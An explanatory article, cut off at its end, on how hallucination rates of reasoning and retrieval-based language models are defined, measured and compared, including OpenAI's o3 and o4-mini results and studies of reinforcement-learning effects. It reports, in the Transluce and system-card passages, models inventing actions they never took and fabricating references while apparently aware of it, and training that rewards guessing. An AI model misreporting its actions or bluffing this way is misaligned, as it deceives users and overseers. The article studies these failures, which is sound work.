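# Hallucination rates that remain after mitigation in reasoning models and retrieval-based tools

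## What a hallucination rate counts

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. People use these models to answer questions, summarise documents and do legal research, but the models sometimes state false things as confidently as true ones. Researchers call a statement a hallucination when a model presents it as fact but it is false or its cited source does not support it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

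Developers try to reduce hallucinations by training models to reason before they answer, giving them documents or web search to draw on, teaching them to decline when unsure, and checking answers afterwards. Any such measure is a mitigation, and the hallucination rate that testers still find with it in place is the residual rate. Published rates differ enormously, and much of the difference arises because testers count different things and divide by different totals.

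Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means. In early language-processing research, it meant text unfaithful to a source, such as a summary that departs from its article. Once chatbots began answering questions from memory, writers also used it for false statements about the world. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. All but one of the 24 first authors they surveyed thought the field should distinguish hallucinations from answers that express uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

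### False statements and unsupported ones

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the usual distinction between factuality hallucinations, which contradict real-world facts, and faithfulness hallucinations, which contradict the text the model was given. For example, if an article reports that the US regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary saying the regulator rejected it contains a faithfulness hallucination. The two types often occur together, but a summary that accurately repeats an article's mistakes contains false statements without contradicting its source.

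Tools that cite sources can also make a true statement but support it with a bad citation. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), which tested AI products for lawyers, illustrates this with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer of yes that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges* is correct and grounded. If it instead cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, the answer is still correct, but the paper calls it misgrounded because the source does not support it. An answer of yes with no citation is ungrounded. The paper's hallucination rate counts incorrect and misgrounded answers. It leaves out ungrounded ones, which assert nothing false and are classed as incomplete.

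Groundedness is whether the source an answer relies on supports what the answer says. Computer scientists usually ask only whether the answer sticks to the documents the system supplied. Magesh and colleagues also require the document to be the right law for the question, so they would count an answer that accurately reports a ruling from the wrong jurisdiction as a hallucination, while the computer scientists' definition would not. The stricter definition suits readers who check an answer less carefully when it includes a link. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "legitimacy laundering" for this effect, in which retrieved documents lend a claim authority even where the cited passage does not justify it.

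### Reasoning, retrieval and abstention

A reasoning model is trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), models trained this way learn to try different strategies and to recognise their mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such systems as having become mainstream since January 2025, with large gains in hard mathematics, coding and science. Reasoning is less obviously useful for plain factual questions, because a fact such as a stranger's birthday cannot be derived, though it might at least expose a shaky guess. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) reported that the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined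 factual questions more often than their ordinary counterparts, and suggested that they may use the reasoning to recognise what they do not know. The later model o4-mini did not keep this tendency, as the figures below show.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers using both the question and the passages. For example, if a user asks when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, a RAG system looks up the case in a legal database and gives the record to the model. Web search works the same way, with the internet as the collection. A closed-book model, which has no search or supplied documents, has to rely on what it learned in training, and that may be very little for an obscure case. RAG can still produce errors because the search may return the wrong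 passage or the model may misread the right one. In both cases, the reader sees a confident answer with a link.

Abstention is declining to give a specific answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions that a model does attempt. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get a model to abstain. A developer can let the model answer every question, then use a separate confidence estimate to withhold answers that fall below an adjustable threshold. Or the developer can train the model to abstain, for example by awarding +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, but the model's answer rate is then hard to change. Abstention lowers coverage. In the tests of *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of general knowledge, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined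 about half the questions.

### One set of results, three rates

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with a single answer each, such as which US television station first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV). The question writers kept a question only if OpenAI models got it wrong in at least one of four attempts. Hallucination rates on SimpleQA are therefore far higher than a user would meet in ordinary conversation, and they are useful mainly for comparing models.

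Each answer gets one of three grades: correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if the model hedges it with "I am not totally sure". Under the definition that Kim and colleagues favour, the hedged answer would count as expressed uncertainty, not as a hallucination.

OpenAI's research post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for two of the company's smaller reasoning models, the older o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The first three rows of the table below are OpenAI's figures, and the last three are calculated from them by division.

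| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions | about 76% | about 54% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | about 99% | about 33% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, which OpenAI uses to support its theory that scoring models on accuracy teaches them to guess. The newer model does better on all three error rates, but by very different margins, and each rate measures something different.

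Dividing wrong answers by all questions gives the share of questions that a model answers falsely. OpenAI calls this figure the hallucination rate here. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could lower it by withholding answers at random, without making any better decisions. As a rough estimate from the table, if o4-mini had withheld answers at random until it attempted only 48% of the questions, as the other model did, it would have been wrong on about 36% of all questions. Random withholding would therefore account for about 39 of the 49 percentage points between the two models, leaving about 10 for better answers or a better choice of when to answer.

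Dividing errors by attempted questions measures how far a user can trust an answer the model gives. Abstaining at random would not change this rate, so the drop from 76% to 54% reflects a real difference in the answers given. But the rate ignores how many questions went unanswered. Zhang and colleagues compare a hypothetical model that attempts 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that attempts 80% and gets 90% right. The first has the lower error rate on both measures described so far, yet it answers only 4.95% of all questions correctly, against 72% for the second. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. They therefore propose comparing error rates at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions attempted. OpenAI's figures do not allow this, because they don't show how o4-mini would have done on the 48%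 of questions it was most confident about.

Dividing wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly shows how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. On this measure, o4-mini did so nearly every time and gpt-5-thinking-mini one time in three. The benchmark AA-Omniscience defines its hallucination rate this way. The rate can be high even for a very accurate model. A model that gets 90 questions of 100 right, gets 9 wrong and declines 1 has a rate of 90%, while one that gets 10 right, gets 45 wrong and declines 45 has a rate of 50%.

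Authors seldom say whether a hallucination rate is a share of all questions or only of those the model attempted. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses the term for wrong answers over all questions, while *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) uses it for wrong answers over attempted questions. The choice can considerably change the gap between two models. *KGHaluBench* reports that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of questions, with hallucination rates of 30% and 58.67% over all questions. Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%, so their rates over attempted questions are roughly 44% and 60%.

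### Claims and whole answers

A SimpleQA answer contains one fact, but a biography or legal memo may contain dozens, so testers can count errors in two ways. The claim-level rate is the share of factual claims that are wrong, and the response-level rate is the share of answers with at least one serious error. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports both for ChatGPT conversations, but its claim-level figure includes minor errors while its response-level figure counts only major ones. It uses "hallucination rate" both for a share of claims and, a few paragraphs later, for a share of questions in its SimpleQA results.

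A low error rate per claim can mean a much higher error rate per answer. If 1% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, about 9.6% of ten-claim answers contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^10). With fifty claims per answer, the figure rises to about 39%, though a developer can still truthfully advertise the product as 99% accurate.

The assumption that errors are independent is questionable, though, because real errors tend to cluster in the same answers. If 100 answers contain ten claims each and 10 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, the share of faulty answers can be anywhere from 1%, if all the errors fall in one answer, to 10%, if each falls in a different one. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three AI tools on questions about a set of documents and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers, with averages per faulty answer of 4 for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT.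 That comes to about 31 errors, which would have affected about 22 of the 40 answers if they had been scattered at random. The sample is tiny, but it shows why a response-level rate calculated from a claim-level rate should not be treated as a measurement.

Length further complicates the conversion because the claim-level rate rises as answers get longer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) considers several possible reasons. An early mistake may lead to later ones, the model may lose track of its own text as it gets longer, or it may run out of facts it has learned well and turn to ones it has learned badly.

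### Who decides that an answer is wrong

People are the most trusted graders of open-ended work, but they are slow. Magesh and colleagues reviewed the answers to their 200-odd legal queries by hand. Short questions are faster to grade because the test's makers write reference answers in advance and the grader only has to compare. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a ChatGPT model do the comparing, and they disagreed with two of the 300 grades they checked. The reference answers were a bigger problem. When another person independently answered 1,000 of the questions, 2.8% turned out to have real defects, such as ambiguous wording or conflicting answers on reputable websites. A perfect model might therefore be marked wrong on nearly 3% of SimpleQA.

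Long answers have no reference answer to check against, so developers use a model grader, a language model that judges whether another model's statements are correct, often using web search. OpenAI had people recheck the claims its grader had assessed for GPT-5, and the two agreed on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people had. Even so, disagreement on 25% of claims is large compared with a hallucination rate of a few percent.

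Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what a grader's mistakes do to a score. They write the formula for accuracy; turned round for errors, it runs as follows. Let *e* be the true error rate, *s* the share of wrong claims that the grader catches, and *f* the share of right claims that it flags by mistake. Then, on average,

measured rate = *s* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)

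A fairly good grader might catch 90% of wrong claims and wrongly flag 2% of right ones. It would measure a true hallucination rate of 30% as 28.4%, which is close. But it would measure a true rate of 1% as 2.9% and a true rate of 0.1% as 2.1%, so a tenfold improvement would lower the measured rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Even a flawless model would score 2%. Lee and colleagues show how to correct for these errors using a sample that people have also labelled, but at low rates the correction is sensitive to small changes in the grader's false-alarm rate. If that rate were 2.5% instead of 2%, a measured rate of 2.9% would mean a true rate of about 0.4% instead of 1%.

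In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, check each claim against European guidelines. They then audited all 606 claims that the checker had flagged on its first pass. Only 284 were true hallucinations. The checker was wrong about 235, and the other 87 came from a different source or a different edition of the guidelines. Based on a physician's blind review of 100 claims the checker had accepted, they also estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a margin from 0.7% to 6.7%. GPT-4.1-mini was an old and cheap model by 2026, and a stronger checker might do better. But their complaint about the field still holds, because most published evaluations of such systems treat the checker's verdicts as correct.

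### Three meanings of "floor"

A floor is a level that the hallucination rate does not fall below. Writers use the word for three different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved a minimum hallucination rate for language models, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to cover prompts and "I don't know" answers. In the later paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The minimum applies to a model that has only been through pretraining, where it learns to imitate text. A similar minimum may or may not hold for a finished product with further training and search added.

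An observed plateau means that the measured hallucination rate has stopped dropping from one model release to the next. No theorem guarantees that it will last, and the next model may have a lower rate. The test itself can also cause a plateau. With the grader above, which has a 2% false-alarm rate, scores would level off near 2% however good the models became.

The word can also mean a limit that holds only if the model must always answer. Some questions have no answer that anyone could find, and a model that has to answer them anyway will get most of them wrong. OpenAI argues in its post that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. Its rate is zero over all questions and over questions not answered correctly, but undefined over attempted questions, because it attempts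 none.

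## OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini: newer reasoning models with higher rates

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which it described as excelling at hard problems in mathematics, coding and science. It also published a system card, a document describing its safety tests of the models. On PersonQA, an internal test that asks questions about people, OpenAI (2025) reported hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for its older reasoning model o1. Accuracy was 59% for o3, 36% for o4-mini and 47% for o1.

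The result attracted attention because reasoning had seemed to reduce hallucinations. In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) reported a PersonQA hallucination rate of 20% for o1 and 30% for its ordinary chat model, GPT-4o, and concluded that o1 hallucinated less often. The small reasoning model o1-mini also had about half the rate of its ordinary counterpart, GPT-4o-mini. Four months later, o3 had a higher rate than either o1 or GPT-4o.

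### The PersonQA test

OpenAI describes PersonQA as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people. The facts fall into 18 categories, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers a web research tool built on an early version of o3. While testing that tool, OpenAI found that some of PersonQA's reference answers were out of date. For example, the tool might correctly list more children for a well-known person than the answer key did, and be marked wrong. OpenAI did not report how often this happened, and other models could be marked wrong for the same reason.

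OpenAI has not released the questions, and its system cards from this period don't state how many there are, how the company chose the people, or how it graded the answers. Outsiders therefore cannot rerun the test or calculate a margin of error. The gap of 17 percentage points between o1 and o3 is still unlikely to be due to chance, because a gap that large would rarely occur by luck even on a test with only 100 questions.

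In July 2025, OpenAI published better results for o3 with web browsing switched on and explained that the April figures came from tests without it. The research tool, which always searched the web, got 86% of PersonQA questions right and 13% wrong. Since o3 could also browse in ChatGPT, the 33% figure mainly describes its answers from memory.

### More answers and more errors

OpenAI did not make clear in the April card what the percentages are shares of. The most natural reading is that accuracy and hallucination rate are both shares of all questions, and that the remainder is questions the model did not answer. This fits the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published that August, in which OpenAI defined the hallucination rate as how often the model answered the question incorrectly. In the April card, OpenAI wrote that PersonQA measures accuracy on attempted answers, which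 suggests that it left out the questions a model declined. But the two figures would then add up to 100%, and they add up to 92% for o3, 84% for o4-mini and 63% for o1.

Accuracy could also be a share of all questions while the hallucination rate is a share of attempted ones. OpenAI's results for o4-mini on SimpleQA, the public test of short factual questions, count against this. The August card gives an accuracy of 23.4% and a hallucination rate of 75.0%. If both are shares of all questions, o4-mini declined 1.6% of them. If the hallucination rate is a share of attempted questions only, it declined about 6%. OpenAI has separately reported that the model's abstention rate on SimpleQA is 1%, which fits much better with both figures being shares of all questions.

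The table below therefore assumes that both figures are shares of all questions. It includes earlier results for comparison. The o3-mini figures come from OpenAI's January 2025 card, and the GPT-4.5 figures come from its February 2025 card. The last two columns are calculated.

| Model and date of card | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
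| GPT-4o, December 2024 | 50% | 30% | 20% | about 38% |
| o1, December 2024 | 55% | 20% | 25% | about 27% |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 22% | 15% | 63% | about 41% |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 78% | 19% | 3% | about 20% |
| o1, April 2025 | 47% | 16% | 37% | about 25% |
| o3, April 2025 | 59% | 33% | 8% | about 36% |
| o4-mini, April 2025 | 36% | 48% | 16% | about 57% |
| o4-mini, August 2025 | 36% | 36% | 28% | about 50% |

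In the April results, o1 left more than a third of the questions unanswered, and o3 left fewer than a tenth. o3 attempted about 1.46 times as many questions as o1, and the share of its attempts that were wrong was about 1.41 times as high. Multiplying these factors gives the doubling in the hallucination rate, so roughly half of the increase came from o3 answering more questions and half from its answers being wrong more often.

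o3's error rate may have been higher because it attempted more questions, not because it had less factual knowledge than o1. For every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If o3 did exactly as well as o1 on the questions o1 attempted, it got about 59% of the extra ones wrong, which is plausible if those were harder questions that o1 had declined. In that case, o3 would have at least as much knowledge as o1 but be worse at declining questions it would get wrong. OpenAI could check this by comparing the models when they answer the same share of questions, for example by scoring o3 on the 63% it was most confident about, but it has not published such a comparison.

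The value of o3's extra answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each right answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts one, o1 scores 31 points per 100 questions, o3 scores 26 and o4-mini scores −12. o3 outscores o1 only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 points. A user who checks every answer might well prefer o3, but one who copies answers into a report would probably be better off with o1.

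o4-mini did worse than o1 in both respects, with fewer right answers and three times as many wrong ones. OpenAI said it had expected this, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. But o3-mini was also a small reasoning model, and its hallucination rate was only 15%. It achieved this by leaving almost two-thirds of the questions unanswered. When it did answer, it was wrong about 41% of the time, more often than o3. o4-mini got more questions right than o3-mini, but it attempted more than twice as many, and most of the additional answers were wrong. Limited knowledge may explain why a small model cannot answer a question, but it does not explain why o4-mini guessed where o3-mini had declined.

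GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, answered more questions than o3 did and still made fewer errors. It attempted about 97% of the questions and got 19% wrong. OpenAI called it its largest and most knowledgeable model at the time, so its lower error rate may be due to greater knowledge and is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

The difference between o1 and o3 was much smaller on SimpleQA. o3 got 49% of the questions right and 51% wrong, so it answered nearly all of them. o1 got 47% right and 44% wrong. Among attempted questions, the error rate was about 51% for o3 and 48% for o1. Most of o3's additional errors came from questions that o1 would have left unanswered. o4-mini again did far worse, with 20% right and 79% wrong.

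### Explanations from OpenAI and Transluce

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes both more accurate and more inaccurate claims. The PersonQA numbers fit this explanation, but it doesn't account for why o3 answers so much more readily than o1, when OpenAI trained both with large-scale reinforcement learning. The company wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause.

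Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, tested a pre-release version of o3 and found a different kind of false statement, in which the model described actions it could not have taken. In one case reported by TechSpot, o3 wrote that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the results into its answer. Neil Chowdhury, a Transluce researcher and former OpenAI employee, suggested that the reinforcement learning used for these models might amplify problems that the usual later stages of training reduce but do not eliminate.

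OpenAI argues that scoring models on accuracy alone teaches them to guess. If so, this scoring also does nothing to discourage a model from inventing an account of how it reached its answer. Both behaviors could become more common over many rounds of training.

TechSpot presented Transluce's examples as support for Chowdhury's hypothesis, but they are evidence of the behaviour, not its cause. Testing the cause requires comparing models that differ only in their reasoning training, as later experiments have tried to do. The amount of reasoning may matter less than the training. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about things that do not exist, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models but no increase when those models had a larger reasoning budget.

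OpenAI's earlier system cards had already described similar behaviour. Outside testers of the web research tool built on an early o3 noticed that its chain of thought sometimes referred to tools it did not have. In the o1 card, OpenAI described using GPT-4o to check about 102,000 responses to synthetic prompts for signs of deception. GPT-4o flagged 43 (0.04%) in which the model being tested had made something up and its chain of thought suggested that it was aware of this. Most were answers to requests for references to articles, books or websites, which the model could not look up.

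PersonQA only checks facts about people, so it would not detect an imaginary laptop or an invented reference. The same training might have caused both the fabricated actions and the higher PersonQA rates, but neither OpenAI's figures nor Transluce's examples show this.

### The headlines and the doubts about them

The press took the figures as a sign that progress had reversed. TechSpot called them "a reversal of the trend that has defined AI progress in recent years". PC Gamer added in the headline of *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests* that nobody understood why. The OECD's incident-monitor page *OpenAI’s New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks* (2025) lists about two dozen stories on the subject from 18 to 21 April, in Korean, Chinese, Spanish and English. The monitor classed the matter as a hazard rather than an incident, on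 the grounds that the models could plausibly cause harm but had not yet done so.

Some coverage compared hallucination rates without mentioning how often each model declined to answer. TechSpot, for example, cited o3-mini's 14.8% and o3's 33% as evidence that the newer model was more prone to making things up. It also reported that o3 hallucinated more than GPT-4o. o3 did hallucinate on a larger share of all questions (33% versus 30%), but its error rate on the questions it attempted was slightly lower than GPT-4o's.

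In a blog note titled *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) found the rise from 16% to 33% interesting but doubted that it justified dozens of headlines. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA. The section of the card that he quoted on 21 April contained no SimpleQA results, so OpenAI must have added those later. The first stories therefore relied on a single test that nobody outside the company could inspect.

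Later figures give some support to his caution, because PersonQA results have been unstable. o1's hallucination rate was 20% in December 2024 and 16% in April 2025. OpenAI noted in the April card that it had used the latest version of o1 and that results might differ slightly from those at launch. o3's rate was double o1's April figure but about 1.65 times its December figure. o4-mini changed more. Its hallucination rate fell from 48% in April to 36% in August while its accuracy stayed at 36%, so it declined far more questions the second time. OpenAI did not explain the change. A 12-point drop for a model with the same name is large compared with the 17-point gap between o1 and o3 that had caused the alarm.

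The GPT-4.5 card also probably contains a careless labelling mistake. It lists PersonQA scores for GPT-4o of 28% right and 52% wrong, which are the scores OpenAI had reported two months earlier for GPT-4o-mini. Anyone who took the row at face value would conclude that o3 was a great improvement on GPT-4o.

Still, in all of these measurements, o3 and o4-mini gave wrong answers to a larger share of PersonQA questions than o1 did, and the three models ranked in the same order on the public SimpleQA test. But o3 and o4-mini did not hallucinate more than older models on every test. In *HalluWorld* (2026), a controlled test that checks answers against a reference model of a world, o3 had a hallucination rate of 10.2% and o4-mini 14.2%, both lower than o3-mini's 21.0%. However, *RubberDuckBench* (2026) found hallucinations in 10 of o3's 15 answers to questions about code, even though o3 was one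 of the best performers overall.

OpenAI now marks the system covered by the April card as no longer in production. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI write that its successor GPT-5, released in August 2025, hallucinates significantly less, especially when reasoning, but still does so.

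## Experiments on whether reasoning training increases hallucination

Since the release of o3, several research groups have tried to isolate the effect of reasoning training on hallucination. Their experiments bear on three questions that news coverage of o3 conflated: whether reinforcement learning for reasoning raises the hallucination rate, whether a longer chain of thought raises it, and whether any such effect remains in finished commercial models.

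### Pairs of published models

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. The two larger pairs were DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The other four reasoning models were smaller, distilled models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on reasoning generated by R1. DeepSeek did not train these four with reinforcement learning for reasoning.

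Li and Ng used three tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and a grading model judges whether each answer is truthful. HalluQA does the same with 450 questions in Chinese. In HaluEval, the model has to pick the correct answer to a question from two candidates. The reasoning models did much worse on all three. R1's hallucination rate on TruthfulQA was about 55%, against 47% for V3, and on HaluEval it was 48% against 29%. The smaller models did worse still: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave untruthful answers to 63% of TruthfulQA questions, and the distilled version of a Qwen model of the same size did so on 93%.

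Ignorance alone can't explain some of these scores, because random guessing would be right half the time on HaluEval, while QwQ-32B scored 29.6% and the distilled 7B model 11.6%. The false answers may be unusually convincing, or the models may often have failed to give a usable answer. Li and Ng found some unfinished outputs when they examined R1's errors by hand. A response that runs out of space mid-reasoning counts as an error on the test even though it isn't a hallucination.

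Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, got the opposite result for the same two DeepSeek models. They tested twelve pairs of models on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of 17,944 questions, and counted correct answers. The table shows the percentage scores of V3 and R1 in both studies; higher is better.

| Test | Study | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
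|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Li and Ng | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| HaluEval | Li and Ng | 70.6 | 51.8 |
| HalluQA | Li and Ng | 59.1 | 51.1 |
| SimpleQA | Yao and colleagues | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| TriviaQA | Yao and colleagues | 76.8 | 79.0 |

Both results could be correct. Yao and colleagues report accuracy but not how often each model declined to answer, so R1 may have given more right answers than V3 and also more wrong ones, as o3 did compared with o1. The tests also measure different abilities, since SimpleQA and TriviaQA test recall of facts while TruthfulQA targets popular misconceptions. Neither study alone proves that R1 hallucinates more or less, because the result depends on the test used.

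Yao and colleagues think the training recipe explains why some reasoning models improve and others get worse. Developers of flagship reasoning models usually fine-tune the model on written examples of reasoning, then apply reinforcement learning. All four models trained this way got more questions right than their counterparts on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA, though three of them gained a point or less on SimpleQA. Three other models skipped the fine-tuning, and all three got worse on TriviaQA, with one falling from 45.4% to 15.5%. Five more had only the fine-tuning, and their average scores across the two tests fell by 0.4 to 9.6 points. Models that skipped either stage tended to repeat the same flawed idea in different words, or to give a final answer that did not match their reasoning.

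The pattern is only suggestive, because the groups differ in more than the recipe. The models with the full recipe include companies' flagship products, while the developers of many of the others mainly wanted better mathematics scores and did not check factual accuracy. One of the four successes, Qwen3-32B, is also not a comparison of training, because Yao and colleagues tested a single model with its reasoning switched on and off.

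### Rewarding only the final answer

Li and Ng attribute the hallucinations to the reward used in training. In the usual reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and a program checks only the answer, giving 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a question asks which of two film directors was born first. A model could invent both birth dates and still name the right director. It would earn the full reward, and training would make the whole chain more likely, including the invented dates. If another attempt had the true dates but gave the wrong answer, training could make those true statements less likely.

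This reward also encourages guessing, because "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. OpenAI makes the same argument about scoring on accuracy.

Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval cases that V3 got right and R1 got wrong. Most of R1's errors followed from a false step in its reasoning. In the next most common type, R1 reasoned soundly but gave a wrong answer. Sometimes R1 reached the right answer but kept reasoning until it arrived at a wrong one. The sample excludes questions that V3 got wrong and R1 got right, and it doesn't show that the reward produced the false steps.

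Li and Ng also make a mathematical argument. Let *p* be the model's chance of answering a question correctly, and let *v* be the adjustment that training makes to the model after a right answer. With a reward of 1 or 0, an attempt leads to the adjustment *v* with probability *p* and to no adjustment otherwise. The average adjustment is *p* × *v*, and the variance, divided by the square of that average, is

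(1 − *p*) / *p*

This ratio is 1 when the model is right half the time and 99 when it is right 1% of the time. On hard questions, the model therefore learns nothing from most attempts and changes abruptly after a rare success. Li and Ng argue that this makes training unstable, and that a model has to keep producing varied outputs to find any right answers, which raises the risk of fabrication. They add that a model can get stuck if it gives the same wrong answer every time, because it never earns a reward and the basic form of this training gives it no signal to change.

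The argument about getting stuck explains why training might fail to remove an error, but not why it would add one, since a model that receives no adjustment does not change. The argument about varied outputs could explain an increase and is a reason to expect one, but it is not a measurement.

The proposed remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), uses a separate model to compare each sentence of the reasoning with relevant Wikipedia passages. A sentence scores +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. Training then encourages supported sentences even when the final answer is wrong, and discourages contradicted ones even when the answer is right. In the example of the two directors, this would penalize the model for the invented dates.

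Li and Ng trained three models of 7 and 8 billion parameters this way, on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B's hallucination rate fell from 61.8% to 41.6% on TruthfulQA and from 52% to 17% on HaluEval. Its score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. FSPO also did better on HaluEval and MATH-500 than training on the same questions with a reward for the answer alone. So reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without increasing hallucination, at least in small models and where a reliable source exists to check each step against. Li and Ng did not try it on larger models because of the cost.

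### The same model before and after training

Comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning removes most of the differences that complicate comparisons between published models. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, did this with four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then gave it unanswerable questions, such as word problems missing a necessary number. In the prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

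All four models declined to answer less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The models also declined fewer unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, although the training covered only mathematics. Since any definite answer to such a question is made up, this is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can increase hallucination. But the models were already far from reliable before training, when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 70% of the unanswerable word problems.

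Song and colleagues reversed the loss by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding the model for saying "I don't know" to them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined to answer 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, was 85% instead of 90%. The smallest model needed about 30% unanswerable problems to learn the same behaviour.

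Song and colleagues also report that this model declined 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, which they take as a sign that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. The result doesn't show this, because all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical. A model that declined every factual question would have scored just as well.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention much more broadly. Its 20 datasets include questions that rest on a false premise, have no known answer or leave out essential information. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. A good response could decline to answer, express uncertainty or point out what is missing.

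Part of the study followed Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The models became better at abstaining on most types of question during the first two stages, when they learned from example answers and then from preferences between answers. They became worse at this during the last stage, which used reinforcement learning on mathematics and other tasks that a program can check. The results were consistent at 8 and 70 billion parameters, which makes this the largest before-and-after test among these studies.

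People usually quote *AbstentionBench* for a 24% average drop in abstention after reasoning training. That figure comes from two other open models, s1.1 and a distilled version of R1, which learned from examples of reasoning, without reinforcement learning of their own. It is therefore better evidence about the effect of imitating a reasoning model than about the effect of the reward in reinforcement learning. The grader was a small model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

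Kirichenko and colleagues found that the chains of thought often expressed uncertainty that the final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution but fail to state it. If so, reasoning training may weaken a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions more than its ability to detect them. That would also explain why training on a small number of unanswerable problems can restore much of that tendency.

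### Invented tools

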